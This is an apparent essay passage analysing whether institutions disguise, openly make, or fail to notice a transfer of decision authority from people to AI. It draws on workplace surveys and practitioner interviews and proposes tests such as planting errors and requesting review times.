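Surveys show what people say they would oppose, but it is less clear what they would do. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company’s AI* (2026) reports that in an April 2026 survey of 2,400 office workers and executives in the United States and Europe, 29% of employees, and 44% of the youngest generation, admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. Writer, a company that sells AI software, ran the survey with a research firm.

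The figure is a poor measure of moral resistance. "Sabotage" included using unauthorised AI systems and putting company information into public ones, so some of the people counted were using more AI than their employers wanted. Others refused to use the tools or deliberately did bad work to make AI look ineffective. About 30% of those who admitted sabotage did it mainly because they feared for their jobs. People who resist for that reason can be very effective, but a pay rise or a guarantee of employment might satisfy them, whereas it would not satisfy people defending a sacred value.

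The pressure on institutions is easier to document. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) draws on eighteen senior practitioners' accounts of using AI to build and run software. Across the software services companies, the work of checking AI output was growing faster than people's capacity to do it. An employer can then hire more people, use less AI or check less carefully, and checking less carefully has no immediate downside. One bank in the study, however, requires a human in the loop for all its AI systems.

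The most useful disguise for a transfer of authority may be the word "assistant". Allwork.Space's *Americans Support AI Taking 30% of Jobs, According to New Study* (2026) puts support for AI that helps workers at roughly 94% in the Friis and Riley survey, about three times the support for AI that replaces them. The Harvard Business School AI Institute advises business leaders to keep human contact in morally sensitive tasks, be transparent, and frame AI carefully as "augmentation rather than replacement". This advice is honest if the human still does the important part of the job. But a company could follow the advice about framing and ignore the rest, and its customers would have trouble telling the difference.

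*Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) offers another possible label. It contrasts AI that makes moral decisions with AI in a "moral compliance" role. People seem reluctant to let AI make moral decisions, partly because they want a person they can question and hold responsible. The home-care agency could try to avoid this objection by announcing that its software "checks applications against the criteria", which sounds like compliance, even if the criteria are so vague that the software is choosing who gets help. It is speculative, but plausible, that an agency would use the label this way.

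Individuals also have reasons to hide how much they rely on AI. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 remote workers to sort images using AI recommendations. An evaluator's feedback could get them a longer contract. Workers followed the AI less when the evaluator could see that they were relying on it, and this made their work worse. An official with a similar worry might prefer to follow the AI's recommendation and present it as her own judgment. Sorting images involves no taboo, so the workers were presumably afraid of looking incompetent, and people may commonly hide their reliance on AI for this reason even where there is no taboo.

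One of Bosch's interviewees, who works for a renewable energy provider, advised, "Don't mention it's AI; box it in and prove it". He was talking about engineering, and proving that a system works is a good idea. But not telling the public that it uses AI removes their chance to object.

### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Livers and ventilators can run out, but human judgment is usually missing because somebody decided not to pay for it or wait for it. Dialysis in Britain was partly similar, since the shortage was largely one of money. Still, the agency can't cite a full ward, as a kidney unit could. The agency's trade of human authority for money is therefore more obviously taboo than tragic, so it should need more disguise than the kidney unit's rationing did.

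Human attention can become physically scarce if the volume of decisions gets large enough. Suppose a payment company's AI checks a million transactions an hour for fraud, and a human takes ten seconds to look at each one:

1,000,000 transactions × 10 seconds ÷ 3,600 ≈ 2,778 hours of work every hour

The company would need 2,778 people watching screens at every moment, and nobody would call it scandalous that it does not employ them. But the company chose to build a service that works at this speed, much as the health board chose 800 places. A few years later, the resulting shortage of human attention will seem natural and unavoidable.

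Reversal could also be harder than in medicine. Britain was eventually able to treat far more kidney patients because its specialists had always known how. People who hand over decisions to AI may lose the ability to take them back. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who use AI while they are still learning a task may never develop the knowledge to become experts. A practitioner in financial analytics told Bosch and colleagues that AI makes senior engineers much more productive but junior engineers less effective, because the juniors can't tell when it is wrong. If companies then stop training junior engineers, they will run out of senior ones.

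How serious this is depends on how many competent people remain. Suppose it takes two years to train a home-care reviewer, and an experienced reviewer can train four people at a time. If the agency's five approvers are still good at deciding cases, they can train 20 others in two years, and those 25 can train the remaining 59 in another two, bringing the agency back to 84 reviewers after four years. If the five have spent a decade only clicking "approve", there may be nobody able to train new reviewers. The agency could borrow experts from another region or relearn the work from old files, so the loss need not be permanent. It will be hardest to repair if every region has bought the same machine.

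Even an agency with skilled staff may not want to restore human authority. If the machine is more accurate than the reviewers, doing so means accepting wrong decisions for more people. Britain did not face this dilemma with dialysis, because treating more of the patients it could help made them better off.

The loss of authority also has no identified victim. A man wrongly refused a carer is the victim of a mistake, but if the machine correctly grants him one, he has no immediate complaint, even though no human was really in charge of his case. Even statistical lives are easier to defend, because a campaigner can say that screening would prevent 30 deaths but has no similar figure for lost authority. Institutions might therefore meet less outrage than the experiments with Robert suggest, and have less need to hide the change.

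If a man loses his carer because of a machine's mistake, the press will cover his case, and the obvious remedy is to stop the machine making that mistake again. The agency buys a better version and reports fewer errors. Its reviewers then have even less reason to look at the files, so the scandal could leave the machine with more authority than before.

### The case that the transfer is open

The strongest rival explanation is that institutions are openly handing decisions to AI. An engineering consultant who works on underwater vehicles for energy companies told Bosch and his co-authors that people need to be in the loop at the start. Once there is enough confidence in the system, he said, "we can see how we can incrementally release the human". Interviewees from educational technology and enterprise software described a similar path, and an architect of driver-assistance systems expected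 AI to take over much of the routine checking.

On this account, people openly hand over a task once they have seen a machine do it well. This fits the jump from 30% to 58% in the occupation survey. It also fits a defence interviewee's comment that national law requires humans to take responsibility for lethal autonomous decisions, but would change rapidly in an active conflict. A government that repealed this rule would be making an open decision, even if an alarming one.

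These examples come mostly from engineering, though, where few people regard human authority as sacred. The interviewees were also talking to researchers who had promised to keep their organisations anonymous, which is less open than telling the public. Open transfer is therefore plausible for technical work, but much less so for decisions about medical care or benefits, where the law often requires human involvement and the decision letter has a human's name on it.

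### The case that nobody is counting

A more mundane explanation is that institutions don't know how much decision-making they have handed over to AI. At one national digital agency in the same study, 94% of staff use generative AI every day, while the policies on using it are still being written. At the bank that requires a human in every loop, employees copy AI-generated text into their work without recording where it came from, so a manager could not find out how many decisions had come from a machine. Kulveit and colleagues call for ways of measuring human influence, which suggests that institutions are not already tracking it.

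Human authority could pass to AI through inattention or through concealment, which nobody has to intend. The two overlap, but they can be distinguished by how an institution responds when somebody points out the problem. An institution that was merely inattentive should be willing to start recording the AI's part in each decision, particularly as this takes little effort. If managers find reasons not to, they probably have something to lose from what the records would show.

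| | Disguised transfer | Open transfer | Inattention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Institutions insist that a person decides, and resist releasing review times or the results of planted errors | Institutions publish the machine's share of decisions unprompted | Institutions have no figures, but start collecting them when asked |
| Public reaction | Anger on exposure, even where the machine was accurate | Mild while the machine works well, and directed at its mistakes when it does not | Surprise, followed by anger only where people care who decides |
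| Reversal | Institutions restore real review after a scandal, or find a better disguise | Institutions bring people back when the machine performs badly | Institutions correct the problem soon after the first count, if they still have the skills |

UnitedHealth's resistance to handing over records about nH Predict is weak evidence for the first column, because most companies resist when sued. A regulator would learn more by asking 50 similar agencies for their review times, with no lawsuit in progress, and seeing how they respond.

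The three explanations could each be right about different decisions. If disguise is a response to taboo, it should be common where people object to AI on principle and rare elsewhere. Researchers could use the occupation survey to test this. Among jobs that AI does equally well, they could compare how employers describe their software in jobs people want to protect, such as school psychology, and in jobs people would happily automate, such as working a till. If employers call the software an assistant far more often in the protected jobs, that would be some evidence of disguise. But honest employers would show the same pattern, because they would keep real people in the jobs where the public wants them. Researchers would also have to check what the psychologists actually do, for instance by planting errors in the software's output and seeing whether the psychologists notice.
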